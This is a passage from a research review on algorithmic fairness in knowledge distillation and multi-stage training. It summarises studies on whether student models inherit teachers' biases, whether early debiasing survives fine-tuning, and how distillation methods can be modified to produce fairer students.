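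The student has to reduce a debiasing loss and a distillation loss at once, and lowering one may raise the other. The researchers suggest that this conflict traps the student in a poor solution. Distilled students differ only slightly from those trained alone, so any such conflict probably has a modest effect on average.

**Different parts of the network produce the measured answer in teachers and students.** The attention heads, which determine how words in a text influence one another, mostly pushed the output towards that answer in teachers but away from it in distilled students. They also pushed away from it in students trained without a teacher, so distillation may not be the cause.

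#### Three remedies

The most effective remedy was better data. Cheng and colleagues used generated text examples, filtered to weaken the shortcuts, and image sets with equal numbers from each subgroup. The better data reduced the difference on hard data from 7.3 to 5.4 points. The teachers for the text tasks also trained on it, so part of the reduction could come from the teachers.

Distilling through intermediate sizes reduced the difference to 5.9. In this method, a large model teaches a slightly smaller one, which teaches the next, and so on down to the intended size. Each step requires an additional training run.

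Starting the student from its teacher's weights helped least, reducing the difference to 6.5. A smaller student starts with only the teacher's first few layers. This method requires the teacher and student to have compatible designs, so it would not work in the liver-transplant model, where the teacher uses decision trees and the student is a neural network.

The published averages measure the gap between students and their teachers, not how well the students performed. A remedy could narrow that gap by making the teacher worse, so the student's own performance on hard data is a better basis for choosing between these methods.

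### Older evidence that distillation can add bias

Earlier studies found that distillation could make a model worse for some groups than ordinary training would. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) used 34-layer teachers to train students on ImageNet. Compared with students trained on labels alone, the distilled students were 0.4 points more accurate on average but 2.6 points less accurate on the ten hardest classes. The students were as large as their teachers, so a lack of capacity can't explain the drop.

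Distillation's effect on the hardest classes depended on the data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, distillation improved accuracy both on average and on the ten hardest classes. The researchers then removed images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Distillation still raised average accuracy, from 43.2% to 45.4%, but lowered accuracy on the ten hardest classes from 2.3% to 0.9%.

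Lukasik and colleagues traced the harm to classes on which the teacher was confidently wrong. Suppose a teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class 0.6, and the student's loss gives the teacher's targets a weight of 0.8 and the correct label a weight of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the student's combined target is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 for the true class and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the wrong one, so training favours the wrong class even though the loss includes the correct label. A large teacher may make no such errors on its training data, but a student that successfully copies how the teacher generalises will still make similar errors on new examples.

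The paper also reports results by demographic group for random forests that predict income on the Adult dataset. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. Of these results, this is the closest to the liver-transplant case because it uses tree models on tabular data. However, the groups are small, and the paper's summary gives no margin of error.

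#### Stereotypes in language models

In 2022, two teams studied stereotypes in distilled versions of BERT. Their tests mostly measure associations inside the model, such as whether its representation of "woman" is closer to "arts" than to "science". A model can have strong associations without large gaps between groups in its final decisions, and vice versa.

Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, trained students with 1 to 12 layers from 12-layer teachers and measured bias by gender, race, age and illness. Students had broadly the same pattern of biases as their teachers, which suggests they inherited them, but students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers. In most tests, bias peaked at 4 layers. It fell in smaller students, but their accuracy also dropped sharply.

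These results contradicted Xu and Hu's suggestion, made the same year, that compressing language models could make them fairer. Hessenthaler and colleagues objected that the earlier work relied partly on ready-made distilled models and ignored random variation between runs. Their own study has no ordinary students for comparison, so it can't separate lost fairness from new bias. Small size can't be the whole explanation, since even some 12-layer students were more biased than their teachers. But those students started from random weights, while the teachers started from BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of text.

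Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, tested the cause more directly by removing parts of DistilBERT's training loss. The full loss trains the student to predict hidden words, match the teacher's output probabilities and align its internal representations with the teacher's. With all three parts, the average gender bias score was 0.992. The paper reports an average of 0.670 without probability matching, though its six test scores average 0.697. Bias still rose on two of the six tests, and the model's average score on general language tasks fell from 76.7 to 75.2.

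The same study found that models with fewer layers tended to be more biased (correlation −0.82). Both the teacher's targets and the student's small size therefore seem to contribute to the student's bias. Using a debiased teacher reduced the student's bias score only to 0.836, so the student remained considerably biased.

A low bias score can also mean that a model is bad at language. *DiFair* (2023) tests whether models choose the right gender when a sentence makes it clear, and avoid favouring one when it doesn't. Distillation reduced the score on sentences with a clear gender by more than 25% for both models tested. The researchers suggest that distilled models give gendered words lower probabilities in general, which shrinks the difference between "he" and "she" without making the model fairer. This may also explain why Hessenthaler and colleagues found less bias in their smallest students.

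Distillation can also change how bias is distributed across a network. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, found that gender bias was more evenly spread across attention heads in DistilBERT than in BERT. Removing a few biased heads is therefore less likely to work on the student.

### Why do the studies disagree?

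The experiments differ in what they count as bias, which teachers they use and which models they compare.

| Experiment | Bias measured | Teacher debiased? | Distilled student vs teacher | Distilled student vs model without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling in CelebA, temperature 10 | Gaps between age groups | No | EOD slightly worse, DPD better | Better |
| Debiased text and image models | Reliance on shortcuts | Mostly yes | Much worse | Slightly worse |
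| ImageNet, same-size student | Accuracy on the ten hardest classes | No | Not reported | Worse |
| BERT students with 6 to 12 layers | Stereotyped associations | No | Often worse | Not tested |

The two teams that used CelebA measured different kinds of bias on different tasks. In the data, smiling is fairly weakly linked to age, while blond hair is strongly linked to gender. A student that copies its teacher's answers on typical photographs could therefore become fairer at detecting smiles and still rely on gender to detect blond hair.

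A fairer teacher tends to produce a fairer student, though the student is usually less fair than its teacher. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) compared four teachers and found that the less a teacher depended on the sensitive attribute, the smaller its student's equalized odds gap. The experiment used a distillation method designed for fairness, which may preserve more of the teacher's fairness than standard distillation does.

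A teacher that has not been debiased can also be fairer than its student simply because it is more accurate. In the CelebA and HateXplain tests, the teacher made fewer errors than the ordinary student, so its error rates could differ less between groups. Debiasing may be harder to pass on than accuracy because it mainly affects predictions on unusual examples that the distillation data rarely contain.

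A teacher can pass on uneven performance across classes even when the distillation data contain no rare classes. *FERD* (2025) examined five methods that distil from synthetic images, with equal numbers for each class. The teacher was better at resisting deliberately altered images in some classes than in others, and the students followed the same pattern. This finding concerns classes rather than demographic groups.

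Temperature can change how close the student gets to its teacher. If Mohammadshahi and Ioannou had used only a temperature of 1, they would have found almost no effect on EOD for smiling. A study that uses a single temperature could therefore miss an effect that appears at another.

Cheng and colleagues found that larger teachers didn't reliably help, but Lukasik and colleagues found less harm with larger teachers. Compared with ordinary training on ImageNet, distillation lowered 18-layer students' accuracy on the hardest classes by 3.8 points with an 18-layer teacher, 3.6 with a 34-layer teacher and 1.0 with a 50-layer teacher. This comparison is more useful for choosing a teacher than the accuracy gap between student and teacher, which can widen just because the teacher is better.

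For two-stage debiasing, this evidence supports checking the student after distillation, even if the teacher is fair. It gives less support to the idea that the student's gaps come mainly from the teacher. The liver-transplant study didn't include an otherwise identical network trained without distillation, so its results can't show whether the trees passed on a gap or the network would have learned it from the data. The temperature findings don't apply directly to that study, because its distillation doesn't use a temperature.

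### What accuracy hides, and whether repair is possible

A student that matches its teacher's accuracy may not match its fairness. On HateXplain, the ordinary student and the student distilled at a temperature of 9 had similar accuracy (73.3% and 73.7%), but their EODs for race were 6.41 and 2.99.

Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that this is a general problem, because distillation matches only some of a teacher's behaviour, such as its answers to a particular set of inputs, and leaves the rest uncontrolled. Wang's list of what a main score can miss includes performance on subgroups, calibration, privacy and the ability to decline a question. Wang proposes a "Distillation Loss Statement", in which developers report what the student kept, what it lost and why they accept the losses. For a two-stage method, that would mean reporting gaps between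 groups for the teacher, the student after distillation and the final model.

If the student turns out to be worse than its teacher, repeating the distillation may be impossible because developers often don't publish the data. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, developed a repair that doesn't need the original data:

1. Collect pairs of preferred and rejected answers that demonstrate the desired behaviour.
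2. Use a substitute dataset to estimate which parameter changes would most disturb what the model already does.
3. Make one small update towards the preferred answers, while avoiding those disruptive changes.

They tested it on six distilled language models with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Commonsense ethics scores improved by 5.3% to 8.6%, and truthfulness scores by 1.6% to 6.1%. These are relative changes in a log-odds score, not in the number of correct answers. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%.

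The results compare the models before and after repair but don't include the teachers' scores, so they don't show how much of any loss from distillation the method recovered. They also don't measure gaps between demographic groups. One could try replacing the preferred answers with a fairness penalty, but that would require data with group labels, and an update that improves average behaviour could still leave the gaps unchanged.

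## Does fairness gained in an early stage survive later training?

Fairness gained in an early stage usually survives later training only in part, and sometimes not at all. The question arises whenever a later stage changes weights that an earlier stage debiased, as the end-to-end stage may do in the liver-transplant model. Most of the evidence comes from models pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on a smaller one for a specific task. In nearly all of these experiments, the second stage has no fairness penalty, so they show how well an early correction lasts without further correction.

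### The bias transfer hypothesis

The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning. If it is right, debiasing a pretrained model once would help every model that people build from it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the hypothesis and tested it on RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. They used two tasks:

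- **Occupations.** The model predicts which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The gap is the true positive rate for people whose biographies used "she" divided by the rate for people whose biographies used "he".
- **Toxic comments.** The model flags toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The gap compares how often it wrongly flags harmless comments that mention a particular identity, such as "gay", with how often it wrongly flags harmless comments in general.

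Before fine-tuning RoBERTa, the researchers added random noise to its word embeddings or replaced its pretrained weights with random ones. They also applied SentDebias, which estimates a gender direction in the embedding space and subtracts each word's component along it.

Debiasing barely changed the gender gaps that remained after fine-tuning. With SentDebias, the model still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from "he" biographies as from "she" biographies. Even with debiasing at 50 times the standard strength, the gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the untreated model. The correlation shows only that the pattern of gaps stayed the same, since it would be 1 even if every gap had halved. But the surgeon figure suggests that their size stayed much the same too.

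The version without any pretraining is even stronger evidence, because it can't have inherited anything. Its occupation gaps still had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pretrained model, so the biographies alone must be enough to produce the pattern. On the toxicity task, the correlation was 0.64, and the typical gap shrank a little, though the largest gaps did not. The toxicity result is less informative about usable models, because accuracy was only 67.4% without pretraining, compared with 94.3% with it.

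RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning partly predicted its later gaps, with a correlation of 0.43 for occupations. But occupations that RoBERTa associates with "she" also tend to have more "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data. Steed and colleagues used a regression to separate the two influences. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the true positive ratio. A 0.3 reduction in the pretrained model's log-probability gap, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

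### Why rebalancing the later data did little

To test whether the fine-tuning data explain the gap, Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had more equal numbers of "he" and "she". The resulting gaps still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. For the toxicity task, they removed mentions of identity terms from the fine-tuning data, which again made little difference unless they also skipped pretraining. The table gives the correlation with the original model's toxicity gaps.

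| Starting point | Identity terms kept in fine-tuning data | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the original model) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The table suggests that pretraining and fine-tuning can each supply much of the same bias, because the pattern disappears only when both sources are removed. This is a good argument for intervening in both stages, whereas the regression alone would suggest ignoring pretraining and fixing the later data. However, skipping pretraining is a far more drastic step than debiasing it.

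The pretrained model labelled the one-word text "gay" as toxic. If it learned that association from insults on the web, deleting the word from the fine-tuning data only removes the chance to correct it.

For occupations, resampling to equal numbers of biographies does not change their wording, so a model can still infer gender from words such as "mother". Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) tested this with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. Resampling again failed. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words in BERT's vocabulary with embeddings closest to those of "he" and "she", which reduced the gap in every occupation.

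Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, also reduced the gap by changing the text. For each biography, they added a copy with the gendered words and names swapped but the same occupation. Rebalancing therefore seems to have failed because it changed how many biographies of each kind the model saw, but not the clues inside them. Steed and colleagues did not test a fairness penalty in the final stage, which differs from both methods because it acts on the gap whatever clues produce it.

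### Did the early debiasing remove the bias at all?

A gap that persists after fine-tuning may mean that the model relearned a bias, or that the early treatment never removed it. To check for the second possibility, Tokpo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the embeddings of words like "she" and "woman" from those of words like "he" and "man", then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". If debiasing had removed the gender information, the probe would have sorted these words no better than chance.

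In ALBERT, another relative of BERT, the classifier sorted them almost as accurately after SentDebias as before, but with less confidence. Fine-tuning can strengthen a weak signal like this, so an early bias score can improve a lot without making much difference later.

Two popular scores gave conflicting results about which treatments worked. SEAT compares the distances between embeddings, while LPBS compares the probabilities the model assigns to "he" and "she" in sentences about a stereotyped word. Context-debias greatly improved the SEAT score but worsened the LPBS score, and SentDebias did the opposite. Tokpo and colleagues argue that LPBS, which Steed and colleagues used for occupations, is a poor match for SentDebias because SentDebias doesn't alter the model's internal representations.

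This criticism weakens one part of the case against the bias transfer hypothesis, but the tests with random noise and random starting weights don't depend on SentDebias. Tokpo and colleagues also debiased models with three methods and then fine-tuned them. None of the methods significantly reduced the true positive gap without a change to the fine-tuning data. The smallest gaps came from swapping gendered words in both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data.

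### An early correction that partly carried over

Results were more encouraging in an experiment whose early stage resembled the later one. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa twice. They added a fairness treatment in the first round, then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the whole model again without any treatment.

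In the hate speech experiments, the treatment penalized the model for how much its prediction changed when a group term, such as "Muslim", was deleted from the text. The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table gives the sum of the differences between each group term's false positive rate and the overall rate, measured on 77,000 sentences made from templates. A lower score is fairer.

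| First round → second round | One round, no treatment | Two rounds, no treatment | Two rounds, treatment in the first | One round, with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Comparing the two-round columns isolates the effect of the early treatment. When both rounds used Gab posts, the treatment reduced the score by 43%. When the rounds used different sources, the reductions were only 13% and 17%, within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over a single untreated round came from the extra round of training rather than the treatment. Treating the final round worked much better in all three cases.

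Results on other measures are mixed. For Gab → Stormfront, early treatment clearly improved accuracy on 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences that mention a group, from 77.0% to 81.2%. The gap in false positives on Stormfront posts didn't improve, though that test has far fewer examples.

In one experiment, debiasing an earlier round of training worked better than debiasing the final round. The task was to detect toxic tweets without wrongly flagging African American English. Debiasing the final round reduced accuracy on tweets in that dialect from 78.8% to 77.5%, while debiasing an earlier round on a different dataset raised it to 81.2%.

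In another experiment, Jin and colleagues trained a model first to predict occupations and then to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The first round of training widened the performance gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences from 8.0 points to 10.5, and the debiasing treatment reduced it only to 9.3.

#### Why some corrections last

Jin and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. When training with a penalty has converged, the gradients of the task loss and the penalty are equal and opposite. The next stage drops the penalty, so nothing cancels whatever gradient the task loss had.

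In an invented example, let g be the gap between two groups, let the task loss be (g − 0.3)² and let the penalty be g². Their sum is lowest at g = 0.15, but the task loss still has a slope of −0.3 there, so training without the penalty widens the gap again. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.3, the gap reaches about 0.25 after ten steps.

An early correction lasts better if the model reaches a solution where widening the fairness gap would do little to improve task performance. Jin and colleagues found signs of this in their hate speech models. After the early debiasing, group terms had little influence on the predictions, and both that influence and its gradient stayed small throughout the second round of training.

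In the same study, changing the weights less in the later stage did not consistently help the correction last. Freezing everything except the new last layer improved the template score for Stormfront → Gab from 12.2 to 7.8, but worsened it for Gab → Stormfront from 6.9 to 8.2. For tweets in African American English, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. The models also became worse at their tasks. The researchers suggest that a frozen network has less capacity to represent the new task and so relies on simple, misleading clues.

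### Biases that later data never correct

Research on images shows more directly how an early bias can survive. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a linear classifier. For an example with inputs x and label y, the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(w · x) − y) × x

where w is the vector of weights and σ turns the score into a probability. Each weight's gradient is the prediction error times the matching input. Suppose a classifier has learned a weight of 2 for pointed ears and 3 for a yellow square in the corner of the photograph. If no photograph in the new dataset contains a yellow square, that input is always zero, so its gradient is always zero and the weight stays at 3 however long training lasts. If squares appear at random in all classes, they cause errors, and training shrinks the weight.

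In a deep network, changes to shared layers can also affect features that are absent from the new data. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network on these images, and then adapted it to other image datasets. Even when the new data contained no squares, adding one to a test photograph still caused errors. The effect was strong when only the last layer was retrained and weaker when the whole network was retrained.

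Adding squares to the new data evenly across all classes removed the bias when the whole network was trained, but not when only the last layer was trained.

Such a bias can also arise without being planted deliberately. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, and networks trained on it respond strongly to round yellow shapes and chain-like patterns. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such networks on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and found that overlaying these features on the test images still skewed the predictions. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were barely affected.

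#### A bias that balanced data did not remove

The most relevant test for demographic fairness used faces from CelebA. Salman and colleagues first trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 different photographs, with equal numbers of men and women in each age class. Even when they retrained every layer, the network was still more likely to call men old and women young than a network first trained on balanced data.

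It isn't clear why balanced data removed the effect of the yellow square but not the link between gender and age. Perhaps the network could ignore the square without losing anything else, whereas the features it used to predict age also responded to gender. Training would then have to rebuild those features.

### How much new data does it take?

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained one network to classify gender, which gave it strongly gendered features, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 photographs to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured the difference in false positive rate between women and men.

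For seven attributes, the gendered network ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other three. For the remaining four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it did. A regression linked inherited bias to two properties of the task:

- **Correlation.** The more strongly the attribute went with gender in the fine-tuning data, the more the pretrained bias mattered.
- **Salience.** Pretrained bias also mattered more for attributes that were hard to see compared with gender. Bags under the eyes are harder to spot than glasses.

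The amount of data also mattered. The gendered network and a comparison network reached similar gaps after about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky next tried to reduce the gap by changing the composition of the fine-tuning data, while keeping the test data the same. In the original data, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The table shows the results for a network pretrained with MoCo, a widely used method. A negative gap means more false positives for men.

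| Women among people with bags under their eyes | AUC, new photographs | Gap, new photographs | AUC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (original) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Replacing some of the photographs nearly eliminated the gap but modestly reduced AUC. Reweighting the existing photographs helped less but needed no new data. Results were noisier on a more varied collection of everyday scenes, though the researchers still found a mix of data that reduced the gap without reducing AUC.

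A related experiment on groups missing from the pretraining data compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with one pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse collection. Both were fine-tuned on 128 photographs, 10% of them from the diverse target collection, and then tested on recognising household objects from around the world. The ImageNet network scored 8.4% and the GeoDE network 13.1%. Raising the share of target photographs to 20%, or about 13 more of them, lifted the ImageNet network to 21.7%, a larger gain than switching to the GeoDE network.

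#### Why the two image studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. That explanation fits the yellow square result, but not the link between gender and age, which persisted even when every layer could change.

More importantly, the two teams made different comparisons. Salman and colleagues gave a biased network and an unbiased one the same fine-tuning, then checked whether they still differed. Wang and Russakovsky tested whether changing the data could reduce the total gap. With women at 40% instead of 20%, the fine-tuning data are less skewed than the test data, which tends to reduce the network's reliance on gender, wherever it learned that reliance. The final gap could therefore be small even if the network still has an inherited bias, because the new data happen to offset it. That may be good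 enough for a developer who cares only about the final gap, but the offset could fail if the model is later used on a different population.

The early training also differed. Salman and colleagues taught their network the final task with the bias built in, while Wang and Russakovsky taught theirs to recognise gender before giving it a different task. A two-stage model that learns to predict the same outcome in both stages, as in the liver study, is closer to Salman and colleagues' setup.

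### Language models that change little after pretraining

Many developers now adapt large language models by writing prompts, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias transfers when models are adapted this way. They used two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, and the main task was to decide which of two people in a sentence a pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose the person with that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she".

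Earlier studies often used one fairness measure before adaptation and an unrelated one afterwards, which can hide a real link. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared both kinds of measure across 19 language models. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute its finding of little transfer to mismatched measures and noisy data, so they used the same measure for a model's plain next-word predictions and its answers to prompts. The correlation between the two across 40 occupations was at least 0.94 for every model. In a question-answering task, it was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

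A high correlation is unsurprising because the weights stay the same. But prompting did reduce the average bias, from 22.0% to 9.9% in the larger Llama model and from 36.9% to 27.8% in the smaller one. In the smaller model, the whole improvement came from sentences with a clear correct answer, where the bias fell from 27.7% to 7.3%. In ambiguous sentences it rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%. The prompt apparently helped the smaller model find the right answer when there was one, but did not help it avoid stereotypes in ambiguous sentences.

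Prompts meant to reduce bias had uneven effects. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models*, an earlier version of the research, found correlations of at least 0.92 even when the model was prompted to be fair. In the later study, prompts that reversed the usual stereotypes, such as by stating that all drummers are women, reduced the smaller Llama's average bias from 27.8% to 18.1% and reversed its pattern. Falcon's pattern persisted under the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.87.

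#### Instruction tuning and task training

Instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow requests, changes the model's weights. Sivakumar and colleagues found that it reduced average bias from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon, but the pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost the same (correlations of 0.99 and 0.98).

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found something similar. A correction learned on the original Llama and Mistral models also worked when the researchers added it to the instruction-tuned versions. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify biases from pretraining, which is too broad because the result covers only instruction tuning. Training on a biased task can change a model's bias. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *RobustDebias* that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social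 biases in BERT models, so they debias at that stage.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an early fairness penalty on a large language model. It uses questions with a stereotyped and a non-stereotyped answer, such as whether women or men often struggle to repay loans. The training loss makes the stereotyped answer less likely and the other more likely, and penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities. Another term keeps the model's responses to neutral prompts close to the original ones.

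They then fine-tuned the models, without further debiasing, to predict income, employment and credit risk. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. Across three models, three datasets and three fairness measures, the early treatment improved 23 of 27 results. The improvements were small on Adult, the income dataset, as the table shows. Each cell gives the gap without and then with the early treatment.

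| Model | Gap between the two answers | Adult, demographic parity | Adult, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

The treatment removed at least 85% of the gap it targeted, but only 2% to 3% of the demographic parity gap and 7% to 11% of the equalized odds gap on the later task. Results were inconsistent on German Credit, a much smaller dataset, where the demographic parity gap fell from 0.138 to 0.070 for Phi-3 but rose from 0.050 to 0.118 for Llama-3.1.

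LoRA preserves the original weights, so overwriting can't be the main reason for the small effect on Adult. More likely, the later task had its own source of bias. In Adult, high incomes are much more common among men than among women, so even perfect predictions would have a parity gap of 0.20. Balancing a model's predictions about who repays loans doesn't change the income labels.

### When an early penalty is likely to last

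The amount of later training doesn't reliably predict whether early fairness survives, and the content of the later data seems to matter more. Prompting more than halved one model's average bias without changing any weights, while retraining a whole network on 10,000 balanced photographs left some of its old bias in place. An early correction can last if undoing it wouldn't improve the model's performance on the later task, but it is likely to fade if the later labels or wording reward the same bias.

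Later training is especially likely to undo gains in demographic parity. A parity penalty often suppresses differences between groups that are present in the outcomes themselves, so making predictions more accurate tends to restore the gap. By contrast, if an early penalty stops a model from using a misleading clue, such as the mere mention of a religion in a hate speech task, and the model can do the task well without it, later training is unlikely to make the model use it again.

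The penalties in the liver-transplant study are of this second kind, and both stages use records from the same patients. An early correction would therefore probably fade if end-to-end training can change the distilled network. But the study avoids the mismatch that weakened many of the language experiments, because both penalties compare average predictions of graft failure for the same groups. An early improvement in that measure is relevant to the final model, but the end-to-end penalty has to maintain it.

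## How can distillation be changed to produce a fairer student?

The liver-transplant study added a fairness penalty to an ordinary distillation loss. Other researchers have changed more of the process, including the features that the student copies, the teachers it learns from and the order in which it sees different groups. Most of the resulting students were fairer than ordinary distilled ones. However, when experiments test the parts of a method separately, a simple part, such as drawing equal numbers of examples from each group, often produces much of the improvement.

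### Matching features across groups

An ordinary distillation loss can work against a fairness treatment because it rewards the student for copying an unfair teacher. *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem on CIFAR-10S, in which half the classes have mostly colour pictures and the other half mostly greyscale ones. The paper measures the largest accuracy gap between colour and greyscale pictures within any class. Ordinary training gave a gap of 31.3 points. Balanced sampling, which fills each batch with equal numbers from every combination of class and group, cut it to 7.1. Adding standard distillation from the ordinary network raised it to 20.4.

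Their alternative compares whole distributions instead of copying the teacher picture by picture. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that MinDiff applies to prediction scores. Here the method applies it to features, the numbers that a network computes just before its last layer. For each class and group, D² is the squared MMD, which compares the average similarity within two sets of features with the average similarity between them. The teacher's features come from everyone in the class, while the student's come from one group only. The similarity of two feature vectors x and x′ is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), and D² is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The full loss is

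L = task loss + (λ/2) × sum of D² over all classes and groups

All groups in a class share one target, so lowering the loss also brings the groups closer to each other. If two groups are each within 0.1 of the target, they can be at most 0.2 apart. The target is a mixture of the groups' features, so it still contains their differences, although Jung and colleagues expect the averaging to remove whatever is specific to one group. The loss penalizes a student that places different groups in different parts of the mixture.

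The table gives accuracy and the largest gap between groups, in percentage points. The UTKFace task is to predict age, and the groups are four racial categories. The CelebA task is to predict whether annotators called a face attractive, and the groups are men and women.

| Training | CIFAR-10S accuracy | CIFAR-10S gap | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace gap | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
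| Ordinary (the teacher) | 79.6 | 31.3 | 74.5 | 39.3 | 78.3 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.3 | 34.1 | 76.2 | 41.3 | 78.6 | 22.5 |
| Balanced sampling, no teacher | 82.7 | 7.1 | 75.2 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 5.2 |
| Feature matching, no teacher | 82.5 | 6.2 | 72.4 | 35.0 | 79.8 | 3.0 |
| Feature matching with the teacher | 82.8 | 6.1 | 74.7 | 28.5 | 80.2 | 5.9 |

Both feature-matching rows also use balanced sampling, which alone produced almost all of the reduction in the gap on CIFAR-10S and CelebA. On CelebA, the student was fairer without the teacher. The teacher clearly helped only on UTKFace, where it raised accuracy by 2.3 points and cut the gap by 6.5, though the gap remained large.

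The method seems to work even with unfair teachers. Students stayed about equally fair when their teachers were trained on increasingly skewed versions of CIFAR-10S. But feature matching was just as fair on this dataset without any teacher, so the students may have learned little from their teachers that affected fairness.

Another experiment tested the opposite case, a teacher with no colour bias because it was trained on both versions of every picture. A student that copied this teacher's features on the skewed data still had a large gap, so copying a fair teacher's responses to skewed data is not enough to make a student fair. The gap fell sharply when the teacher processed each picture in both colour and greyscale and the student copied the average of the two feature vectors.

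Feature matching needs a group label for every training example and enough examples of each combination to fill a batch. It may also perform less well when other researchers test it. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of 13 image methods, distillation with a fairness penalty left a much larger gap on CIFAR-10S than undersampling did.

### A specialist teacher for each group

Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Distillation*, deliberately use biased teachers. Their method, FairDi, classifies medical images in three steps:

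1. **Shared features.** Train a network on everyone, with a loss that gives more weight to difficult examples and to groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern. Then freeze everything below the last layer.
2. **Teachers.** For each group, train a new last layer on that group's images alone.
3. **Student.** Train another new last layer on everyone. The targets for each image come from the teacher for that person's group.

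The student's loss is

L = 0.95 × τ² × KL(student, own group's teacher) + 0.05 × weighted task loss

KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and τ is the temperature, set to 1.5. The weights in the task loss work as they do in the first step.

A teacher that works well only for women can help produce a fairer student because it supplies targets only for women, so its mistakes on men never reach the student. Training a specialist teacher for each group also lets each one weight the same feature differently. If a mark on the skin is a warning sign in one group and usually harmless in another, a single classifier has to give it a weight somewhere in between, while each specialist can give it the right weight for its group. The student is also a single classifier, so it can match specialists that disagree only if it can infer a person's group from the features.

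Across five datasets, ordinary training had an average AUC of 0.849 and an average gap of 0.059 between groups. Training with the weighted loss alone raised the AUC to 0.898 and cut the gap to 0.025, while FairDi reached 0.914 and 0.017. The weighted loss therefore achieved about 80% of FairDi's reduction in the gap.

The ablation shows AUC by gender for two of the datasets. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, and PAPILA contains eye images for detecting glaucoma.

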